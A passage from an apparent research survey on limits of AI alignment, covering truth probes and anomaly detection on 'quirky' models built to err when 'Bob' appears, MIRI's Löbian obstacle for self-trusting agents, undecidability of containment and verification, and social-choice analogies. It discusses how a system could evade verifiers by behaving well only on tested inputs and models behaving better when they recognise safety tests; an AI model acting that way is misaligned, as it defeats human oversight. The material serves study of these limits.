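Other researchers ran experiments although the worst case was unsolved. Many used probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input.

Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt published a way to train probes without any correct answers in 2022. They turned each question into two statements, one answering it "yes" (x⁺) and one answering it "no" (x⁻). The probe p gives each statement a probability of being true, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

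[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when the probe is certain that one of the statements is false. True answers have both properties, so the researchers hoped the probe would find them. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers.

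This is a kind of consistency check, and it has the weakness that ARC's breaker had pointed to. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Kenton and Shah, proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the two conditions perfectly. For example, a probe could call "yes" true whenever the question has an even number of letters and "no" true whenever it has an odd number. Its probabilities would always be 1 and 0, so the formula would give zero even though the answers would have nothing to do with the truth. In some of their experiments, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and probes learned to predict that opinion.

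The theorem shows that the two conditions are not enough to identify truth, but it doesn't address whether probes trained on known answers can do so. At EleutherAI, Alex Mallen, Madeline Brumley, Julia Kharchenko and Nora Belrose tested such probes on "quirky" language models, which they had trained to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They checked whether the probes could still recover the right answers from the models' activations.

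They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. Suppose a model's own answers score 0.95 without Bob and 0.55 with him. A probe that scored 0.95 with Bob would recover the whole gap. On twelve sets of questions, the best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap on average, which in this example would be a score of about 0.91. It recovered 75% when the test questions were harder than its training questions.

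The second figure is encouraging for the simplest strategy in the ELK report, which was to train on easy questions and hope for truthful answers to hard ones. But the models could answer the questions correctly before the researchers taught them to fail, and people could understand all of the tasks. ARC's counterexamples depend on a predictor that uses concepts people lack, which these experiments didn't include.

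EleutherAI also used quirky models to test anomaly detection. Mallen and colleagues reported that one detector could flag untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. Later results were less consistent. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* found that methods designed to detect how a model reaches its answer didn't consistently beat simpler ones that used only its activations. Detectors did better when they assessed whole batches of answers, and performed very well on many tasks but not all. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested a wide range of detectors and found none that worked across all models and tasks. It concludes that such detectors may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways of testing them.

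## The Löbian obstacle to agents that trust their successors

In ARC's problem, people have to rely on a model that has information they lack. Around 2013, MIRI was studying a version in which both parties are machines. An AI that can rewrite its own code, or build a better AI, has to judge whether its successor will keep to the same goals. It can't do this by predicting everything the successor will do, because if it could, it wouldn't need the successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, later grouped the two problems under the name "robust delegation".

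Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called an agent that approves of successors like itself a tiling agent, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. According to their announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work at two MIRI workshops, the first of which included Christiano. They began with an agent that acts only on what it can prove.

A year later, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) took up the problem in MIRI's first technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which listed reasoning about more intelligent agents as one of four topics in the design of reliable systems. They compared the work to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of ideal chess play as a search through a tree of moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical chess program without the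 idea of such a search.

### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Löb's theorem concerns any formal proof system S that can do ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. It states that

if S proves "if S proves P, then P is true", then S proves P.

In other words, S can vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it can already prove that statement. The proof takes four steps:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if S proves L, then P".
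2. If S proved L, it could also verify that it had done so, and the two together would give it P. S can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if S proves L, then S proves P".
3. Suppose S also proves "if S proves P, then P". Together with step 2, this gives "if S proves L, then P", which is L itself. So S has proved L.
4. S can verify that it has proved L, so it proves P.

When P is a contradiction, the theorem gives Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

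Suppose a program controls the gates of a reservoir and moves a gate only if it can prove in S that the move is safe, meaning that it won't flood the town below. The program is considering a faster successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. It knows that the successor will make only moves that S proves safe, but to approve the successor, it also needs the premise "if S proves that this move is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, S proves this premise only for moves that it can already prove safe. The program would therefore have to check the successor's moves one by one, which defeats the purpose of having a successor. If its programmers added the premise to S for every move, S would prove every move safe, even opening all the gates in a storm.

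The program can still trust a successor that uses a weaker system. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let S₁ be S₀ plus the assumption that whatever S₀ proves is true, and build S₂ and S₃ in the same way. A program that uses S₃ can approve one that uses S₂, which can approve one that uses S₁, and so on. After three replacements, a program that uses S₀ controls the reservoir, and it can approve only a successor that uses a still weaker system. Each program can prove less than the one it replaced, even though the replacements were meant to be improvements.

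### Escapes that keep the proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented two ways around this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes both as producing an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of proving power. In one, the agents' formal systems get weaker only if someone finds a contradiction in standard set theory, which mathematicians don't expect.

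Fallenstein devised the other, which uses a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. The program now acts only if it can prove "no flood for the next κ hours". Its system has an extra rule that if κ is above zero, any statement the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

Suppose switching to the successor takes an hour. The successor will act only if it can prove there will be no flood for the next κ hours. The original program can conclude that there will be no flood for the first κ − 1 of those hours. It checks the hour of the switch directly, which brings the total to κ hours, so it can approve a successor with exactly the same system and rule.

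This works when the goal is to avoid something, but not when it is to get something done. The program can't prove that it will finish a dam within κ hours, because κ might be zero. It also still can't affirm that its own reasoning is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote that their methods only partly addressed the underlying puzzles, and that they had no satisfactory rule for agents that reason with probabilities.

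*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor think but not act. The successor would pass its proofs to the original program, which would still move the gates. An AI that rewrites itself would therefore have to leave some parts of its code alone. This restriction makes the problem easier, but the successor is no longer independent.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) criticised the whole approach, pointing out that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. It added that an agent's proofs about the world rest on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The criticism is right about the direction of the field, and researchers working on the problem also turned to probability. But a statistical agent still needs a reason to trust a successor whose choices it can't predict.

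### Replacing certainty with probability

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The proof above repeatedly combines statements that S has established. If those statements are certain, so is what follows from them, but an agent that is 99% sure of each of two premises may be only 98% sure of the conclusion. However, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that Armstrong didn't show that such an agent would trust its successors.

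Probabilities bring a paradox of their own. Consider the sentence G, "my probability for G is below 50%". If an agent's probability for G is 30% and it knows this, it should be certain that G is true. If the probability is 70% and it knows this, it should be certain that G is false. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz dealt with this in 2013 by allowing a little uncertainty about one's own beliefs:

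if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The agent can then give G a probability of exactly 50%. It is certain that this probability lies between 49.9% and 50.1%, or within any narrower range around 50%, but it never learns that it is exactly 50%. This approach, called probabilistic reflection, loses very little accuracy. Its main drawback is that no computer could run it.

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others at MIRI published in 2016, can run on a computer, though far too slowly for practical use. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain it as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. The share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement, so 50 cents means 50%. The reasoner is a logical inductor if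 no polynomial-time trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Bayesian theory traditionally has a stricter requirement, that no bookmaker could offer a set of bets that is sure to win money from the reasoner. A bookmaker who knew every consequence of every axiom could easily offer such bets to anyone who didn't. *Logical Induction* avoids the paradox of G by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. A trader can buy shares in G below 50 cents and sell them above it, but must trade less and less as the price approaches 50 cents. At some price nobody wants to trade, and the market settles there.

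The abstract of *Logical Induction* (2016) lists a form of self-trust among the results. Roughly, for any probability p,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, with an error that shrinks to zero as the inductor runs.

Suppose φ is the claim that some huge number is prime. If the inductor learned only that next year it would assign φ a probability above 90%, it would now assign φ a probability of at least about 90%. This is weaker than the premise the reservoir program needed, because the inductor treats its later beliefs as better informed than its present ones without assuming that they are true.

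A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't choose actions, and Demski and colleagues describe two problems with building an agent from one. They want the agent to follow updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. But an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it makes little sense to bind the agent to what it would have wanted at the start. The agent also has to weigh every belief state it might later be in. An inductor gives probabilities to only finitely many statements at a time, and a statement listing all those probabilities is much too long to be among them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a solution to this second problem in unpublished work. An earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski produced an agent of this kind, but not a very good one, and didn't yield a theorem about trust.

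### Cooperation between programs

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem implies that both will cooperate, though it may look as if each would wait for the other forever.

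Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If S proves P, each program will find the proof and cooperate, so P will be true. S can prove this conditional from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem S proves P. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues published this result in 2014. Earlier programs of this sort cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so a trivial difference in the code made them defect. Andrew Critch then extended Löb's theorem to programs with limited time and memory. MIRI announced his work a year late, in its *December 2020 Newsletter*.

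### Why MIRI moved on

MIRI says it began focusing on agent foundations, the programme that included tiling agents, in 2013. In 2017, after what it called changes in its view of the strategic landscape, it began some new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations.

In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) gave several reasons for MIRI's new research directions. Good engineers could contribute to them, whereas the older work needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI also had more money, and the speed of progress in machine learning alarmed many of its staff. Soares listed the discovery of the Löbian obstacle among MIRI's successes, along with logical induction, and didn't describe the obstacle as a reason for leaving the older work.

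Soares also reported that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem" while working on something else. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and MIRI described it as forthcoming in a fundraising post. *Understanding Trust*, which addresses the same problem seven years later, does not cite such a paper. MIRI had decided by then to keep most of its research private, so the public record shows only part of what its researchers tried.

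Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the new directions, an attempt to replace the methods now used to train neural networks, had "largely failed" by the end of 2020. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. It did not cut agent foundations at that point, and the public research it found most interesting that year included theoretical work by Garrabrant.

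MIRI ended its Agent Foundations programme in 2024. In January it said that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. In June it announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. AI had advanced so quickly that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". The leadership had considered keeping the team as a separately funded group under MIRI's sponsorship, but decided against it. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* called the programme "recently discontinued".

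MIRI stopped eleven years after it described the obstacle. These statements attribute the decision to the speed of AI progress, and none gives Löb's theorem as a reason. The theorem may have contributed indirectly, since an easier problem might have yielded more results in the time available. But the 2017 directions had the same leaders and no publicly known impossibility theorem, and MIRI scaled them back more than three years earlier, also because they were too slow. That is a reason not to give the theorem's indirect effect much weight. The partial solutions gave researchers something to build on for a decade, but they weren't enough to keep the programme going once its sponsors thought time was running out.

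### Work on trust outside MIRI

Demski lost his job when MIRI closed the team. In *Leaving MIRI Seeking Funding*, he wrote that people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly what he had been doing, and named the "Tiling Agents program" as his main research. He also planned to work more openly, because he thought secrecy had deprived the research of feedback and slowed it.

*Understanding Trust*, published in March 2025, proves that under certain assumptions an agent that follows updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its response to every possible situation in one decision. If its reward depends only on what it does, and not on how its code is written, it gains nothing by changing the code. But such an agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

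A second version lets the agent decide case by case, knowing only that its later choices will follow the same rule. It needs five assumptions, some of them severe. One limits each self-modification to changing a single response. Another requires the agent to judge the value of a future choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to these agents, but showing that they should trust themselves is still hard, so the theorem was only part of the difficulty.

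Other researchers have kept to logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. Many of these logics assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this about itself. If the agent can also form sentences such as L, Löb's theorem implies that it knows everything, including falsehoods. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction.

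The obstacle still appears in work on self-improving AI. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses it alongside the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the change worthwhile. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It argues that a self-improving system would need an accurate model of how it processes information, makes mistakes and responds to changes in itself.

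## Proofs that alignment or containment is undecidable

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about a successor that uses the same proof system. People who want to approve an AI face a broader limit, because no program can correctly determine whether every other program is safe. Several authors have concluded from this that nobody can contain a superintelligence or verify that an AI is aligned. The mathematics is old and well established, so the dispute is about what follows from it.

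### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some program always answers it correctly in finite time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that has run for a year might still stop the next day.

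To see why, suppose someone had a perfect halting checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the output is "it stops", and stops if the output is "it never stops". The checker is wrong in both cases, so no perfect checker exists.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. Whether a program ever prints the letter X is therefore undecidable, but whether it is shorter than 100 lines can be decided from its text.

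Whether a program is safe depends on its behaviour. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint of their 2021 journal article, give a short proof that applies directly to harm:

1. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
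3. The new program does harm if T stops on I. Otherwise it never gets that far.
4. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether T stops on I. No program can reveal this in every case, so the checker can't exist.

### What the proofs cover

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that never lets the machine act would prevent the harm, but it wouldn't count as containment under this definition. The theorem shows that no program can sort all possible computations into harmful and harmless ones without error. It therefore doesn't show that a machine would escape from a sealed box.

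Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping, to suggest how hard it is in practice to tell whether a program will stop. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 tiny programs with five internal states ever stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, which shows that people can sometimes answer a particular case of a question that no program can answer in general.

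In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Tomás Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who approves programs written by an AI. The gatekeeper may read the code, but must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. What such evidence can establish depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
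| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Watching a program run will reveal a forbidden action if one happens, but can't show that one never will. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians haven't proved or disproved.

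He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A rulebook that makes no mistakes can't approve this program, so the program never performs the forbidden action and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

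Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stay safe after its next rewrite. He adds that supervising one general AI with another doesn't help, because the supervisor is just as hard to verify.

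He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, which goes further than his theorem. Suppose a program outputs a number and a command to open or shut a gate. Each rewrite adds 2 to the number, and the new version shuts the gate if the old number was even and opens it if it was odd. Such rewriting can make a safe program unsafe, as the theorem requires. But a program that starts with the gate shut and the number 0 keeps changing forever, and it is easy to prove that it never opens the gate.

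Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a system can evade any verifier that checks only a limited set of inputs and outputs, by behaving well on those and badly elsewhere. This is a real limit on testing, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that reads code. Such a verifier could establish that a program will never perform a forbidden action because it contains no instruction for that action and no way to add one.

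The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy introduced the term "unverifiability" in 2017 for limits on checking proofs, software and intelligent agents. His survey with Mario Brcic, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021, journal version 2023), collects many such results. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, Brcic and Yampolskiy observed that these results share a method of proof, which builds an object that differs from everything on a list. The contrary program in Turing's argument is an example. Many of the theorems therefore describe the same obstacle, so their number is weaker evidence than it looks.

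Proofs about filters, which screen a model's inputs or outputs, differ from undecidability proofs because their limits depend on how much computation filtering takes. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Ball and colleagues, who constructed models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They also found settings in which filtering outputs takes too much computation. These results concern the worst case, so they don't show how well a filter works on an ordinary model.

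### Choosing which program to build

The simplest reply to the undecidability proofs is that engineers can write one program and prove that it is safe, without needing a checker that works on every program. Neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's prevents this.

Some existing software works this way. The Linux operating system has a verifier that admits an extension to its core only if it can prove the extension safe, so it rejects some safe ones. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with its own proof. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can always return a verdict and meet its requirements exactly when some decidable set includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The gatekeeper doesn't have to classify the remaining programs correctly.

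The drawback is that the gatekeeper rejects some safe programs. In an exhaustive test of very small machines, Pérez-Acle used a crude list that included only machines that contained no forbidden action at all. It included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A more sophisticated list would include more of the safe machines.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply and rejected it. They argue that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those used for scheduling trains, but that a superintelligence would use a general programming language and take the state of the world as input. They think machines couldn't help with epidemics, poverty and climate change otherwise. Their theorem doesn't prove this claim about which machines would be useful, but they are right that the examples so far are narrow. Proving that a program never uses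 a certain instruction is much easier than proving that it never harms anyone, which requires a definition of harm and a model of the world.

### Safe parts and guaranteed halting

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose a way to build systems that are safe by design. Engineers would start with a finite set of components that they have proved aligned and combine them only by operations that preserve alignment, which would yield infinitely many aligned systems. The AI must also always stop after finitely many steps. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input.

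Ordinary neural networks already meet the halting requirement, because they do a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. If inputs are L bits long, an engineer could in principle test all 2^L of them. For a message of 40 characters, at 8 bits each, that is about 2 × 10^96 tests, far more than anyone could run. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it appears, and replacing any output it rejects with a default output that it accepts.

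An example from Melo and colleagues shows how narrow the resulting guarantee can be. A network outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat as a number, and a final step forces that number to lie between 0 and 1. The number can then always serve as a probability, but it can still be high when the picture shows no cat. In the same way, the full design guarantees only that the judge accepts every output, and the researchers acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The default output also has to be safe. A chatbot can usually refuse, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't safely do nothing.

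Halting alone also achieves less than the paper's title suggests. Pérez-Acle describes a program that takes a number n and outputs 1 if another program stops within n steps and 0 otherwise. This program always halts, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 requires deciding whether the other program ever stops. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem because their network's inputs have a fixed size. That assumption is much harder to apply to an agent that works for months and keeps adding to its notes.

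Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system is possible, though it may take too much computation, while checking a property across all possible finite systems is undecidable. A builder who knows which machine she will use needs to check only that machine. The objection matters more if the AI can redesign itself.

The combining step is also difficult. It is easy to prove that two components that always stop will still stop when one runs after the other, but much harder to prove that two harmless components remain harmless together. Großmann argues that alignment does not in general carry over from parts to wholes. He cites experiments by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but did worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that nobody had shown that the single agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

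### Time limits and probabilities

A time limit makes all three of Pérez-Acle's rules decidable, provided the last one covers a fixed number of requests. The gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for the full time and observe what it does. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. A program could run the checker on its own code and do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any answer the checker gives about that program well before the deadline would be wrong.

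A useful guarantee is still possible for short tasks with a clearly defined forbidden action. The digital currency network Ethereum limits how much computation each transaction may use, and a monitor can block a forbidden action when a program attempts it. Neither method helps when the harm comes later, or when nobody thought to forbid the action that caused it.

Randomising the checker doesn't avoid undecidability. Pérez-Acle proves that if a randomised checker were right at least two-thirds of the time on every program, an ordinary program could compute the probability of each verdict and so always find the right one, which is impossible. The proof doesn't rule out a guarantee about typical programs, and he concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical". He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, running each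 for 8 steps missed 30.2%, and running each for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

How reassuring this is depends on whether advanced AI systems are more like random programs or like programs written to defeat the checker. A model that recognises a safety test and behaves better during it resembles the second kind. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests these benchmarks can overstate how safe a model is. He also points out that a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 100 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day.

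The most ambitious proposal for a probabilistic guarantee is Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. None of the undecidability theorems rules this out. Großmann objects that the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate enough, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. The approach therefore looks more promising for systems whose surroundings engineers can describe well than for a general assistant.

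### What authors infer for research policy

The authors draw very different lessons from much the same mathematics. Melo and colleagues want developers to build alignment into a system's architecture instead of adding it to a finished model. Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules to require visible acts, such as publishing a signed statement before acting, because evidence can confirm that a program has complied. When a rule has to prohibit an act, he recommends a conservative list of approved programs or enforcement while the program runs. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably, and propose the contingent solution named in their title.

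Großmann concludes that AI safety is a matter of continual risk management. He wants developers and institutions to monitor the effects of AI after release, reconsider which uses to restrict, and hold the people who deploy AI agents accountable. He contrasts this with MIRI's call to stop AI development until the alignment problem is solved. He thinks that call wrongly treats alignment as a problem people can solve once and for all.

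Neither policy follows from undecidability. MIRI assumes in its demand that the problem has a solution, so it can't base the demand on a proof that there is none. Großmann's case for continual management depends at least as much on his other arguments, for instance that people's values change and that AI systems may help change them. A decision to stop or continue depends largely on how likely a particular system is to cause a disaster, which a theorem about all programs doesn't establish.

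Großmann gathers these proofs to argue that alignment is not solvable, but he names no group that dropped a project because of them. MIRI said it closed its Agent Foundations programme because of the speed of AI progress. It is also unlikely that the proofs led a group to drop a project, because Turing and Rice published their theorems decades before alignment research began, and anyone could have considered the limit before starting. Computer scientists had long before responded to it by studying restricted versions of the problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues call a fruitful area of research. This kind of work continued in alignment after the 2021 article on containment. Guaranteed Safe AI came three years later, and Melo and colleagues cite the article to argue for systems that are safe by design.

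## What followed the impossibility theorems of social choice and logic

Mathematical logic and social choice, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, each faced a proof that contradicted the field's central aim. Kurt Gödel published his theorem in logic in 1931, and Kenneth Arrow published his in social choice around 1950. These cases can show how a field reacts to such a proof, which the undecidability theorems can't do for alignment research because they are older than the field.

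### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three people rank three options:

- Person 1: A, then B, then C
- Person 2: B, then C, then A
- Person 3: C, then A, then B

Two of the group's three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the group picks, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785.

Condorcet and his successors studied particular voting methods. Arrow, who was still a graduate student, instead listed properties that a method might need and asked which methods have them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

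1. **Unrestricted domain.** The method works whatever rankings people have.
2. **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. **Weak Pareto.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** How the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
5. **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

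No method meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of people. The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. His critics answered that nobody should demand all five conditions at once. Arrow himself called them "value judgments" and recognised that meeting every one is sometimes undesirable.

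### Research that gave up one condition

In 1948, before Arrow's theorem appeared, Duncan Black had found a way to avoid cycles. Suppose a group is choosing a room temperature, and each person has a favourite and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Black showed that majority voting then produces no cycle, and that with an odd number of voters the median person's favourite beats every other option. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, points out that no arrangement of A, B and C along a line makes the three rankings above single-peaked, because the middle option could never be anyone's last choice and each of the three options is last for somebody.

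Black's approach gives up the unrestricted domain, so it works only where people's preferences have this shape. Le Breton and Weymark, in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, survey the many attempts to find other suitable restrictions in economic settings.

Amartya Sen questioned a premise that isn't on the list, that the method receives only rankings. Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made "no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. But if two people slightly prefer A and a third would lose her home under A, the rankings don't record how much more the third person has at stake. In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Sen showed that even measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't remove the impossibility unless the method can also compare one person's gains or losses with another's. If those comparisons can be made, which remains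 difficult, a method can satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions by adding up everyone's welfare or by ranking options according to how the worst-off person fares.

Other methods give up independence. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice and one to her second. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C. Option A wins by 8 points to 7. If those two voters move C above A, B wins by 7 points to 6, even though no voter has changed the order of A and B.

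Relaxing the requirement that a group's preferences form a ranking helped less than people hoped. If the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, some set of people can still impose any preference they all share, and each of them has a veto. Methods that choose by lottery avoid this, and they appear again in alignment research.

Sen (2014) writes that Arrow's theorem and the work it inspired have "immensely strengthened our ability to think rationally" about collective decisions. He built his career on this work, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the range of results supports his claim.

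### Strategic voting and mechanism design

The same five voters show why people may lie about their rankings. If the two who prefer B rank A second, they can make B win by pretending to rank A last. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this problem is general. If a method always picks a single winner from people's rankings, and at least three options can win, then either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting or one voter is a dictator.

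Mechanism design, which studies rules that work even when people act in their own interest, avoids the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem by changing its premises. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, bidders have no reason to lie about what the item is worth to them. If the top bids are £10 and £7, the winner pays £7. Bidding less wouldn't lower her price, but it might lose her the item. The theorem doesn't apply because everyone would rather pay less, which restricts the preferences people can have. The field predates the theorem. Leonid Hurwicz began a general theory in 1960, and William Vickrey analysed this auction in 1961. The theorem later made it clearer which settings allow honest reporting.

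John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick responded differently in 1989. They accepted that a profitable lie may exist and looked for a voting rule that makes it hard to find. Under one such rule, a computer can quickly identify the winner, but finding a successful lie is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. This result is about the worst case, as are many of the proofs about checking AI systems. In 2008 Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan showed that such protection can be weak in typical cases. They considered rules for three candidates that treat the candidates alike and aren't close to dictatorships. When voters' rankings are random, a random lie succeeds with a probability that falls only slowly as the electorate grows.

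Nobody now looks for a method that turns any set of individual rankings, with no other information, into a collective ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions, and nobody expects to find a voting rule that never rewards dishonesty. Researchers still study how groups should decide, but they now have to say which condition they are giving up.

### Hilbert's programme and Gödel's theorems

Around 1900 mathematicians discovered that natural ways of reasoning about infinite sets led to contradictions. Some wanted to abandon much of this reasoning, but David Hilbert wanted to keep it. In the 1920s he planned to write mathematics as a formal system of symbols and rules, and then prove that the rules never lead to a contradiction. The proof had to be finitary, meaning it could use only concrete reasoning about finite strings of symbols, a kind of reasoning his opponents also accepted.

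Gödel's theorems apply to any consistent formal system S that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. The first states that S leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor disproved. The second states that S can't prove its own consistency. The main idea of the proof takes four steps:

1. Give every formula and every proof a number. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers, which S can express.
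2. Construct a sentence G that is true exactly when S has no proof of G.
3. If S proved G, it could also verify that it had done so, which would disprove G. A consistent S therefore doesn't prove G, and so G is true.
4. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is consistent, then G". If S also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, which step 3 rules out.

To show that the formal system S can't disprove its Gödel sentence G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. Barkley Rosser removed the need for that assumption in 1936. Löb's theorem, the obstacle for MIRI's self-trusting agents, generalises Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

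Finitary reasoning appears to be a small part of ordinary arithmetic. If all of arithmetic can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, a part of it can't either, nor can that part prove that the theory of infinite sets is consistent. Most logicians therefore concluded that Hilbert's aim, as he had stated it, could not be achieved.

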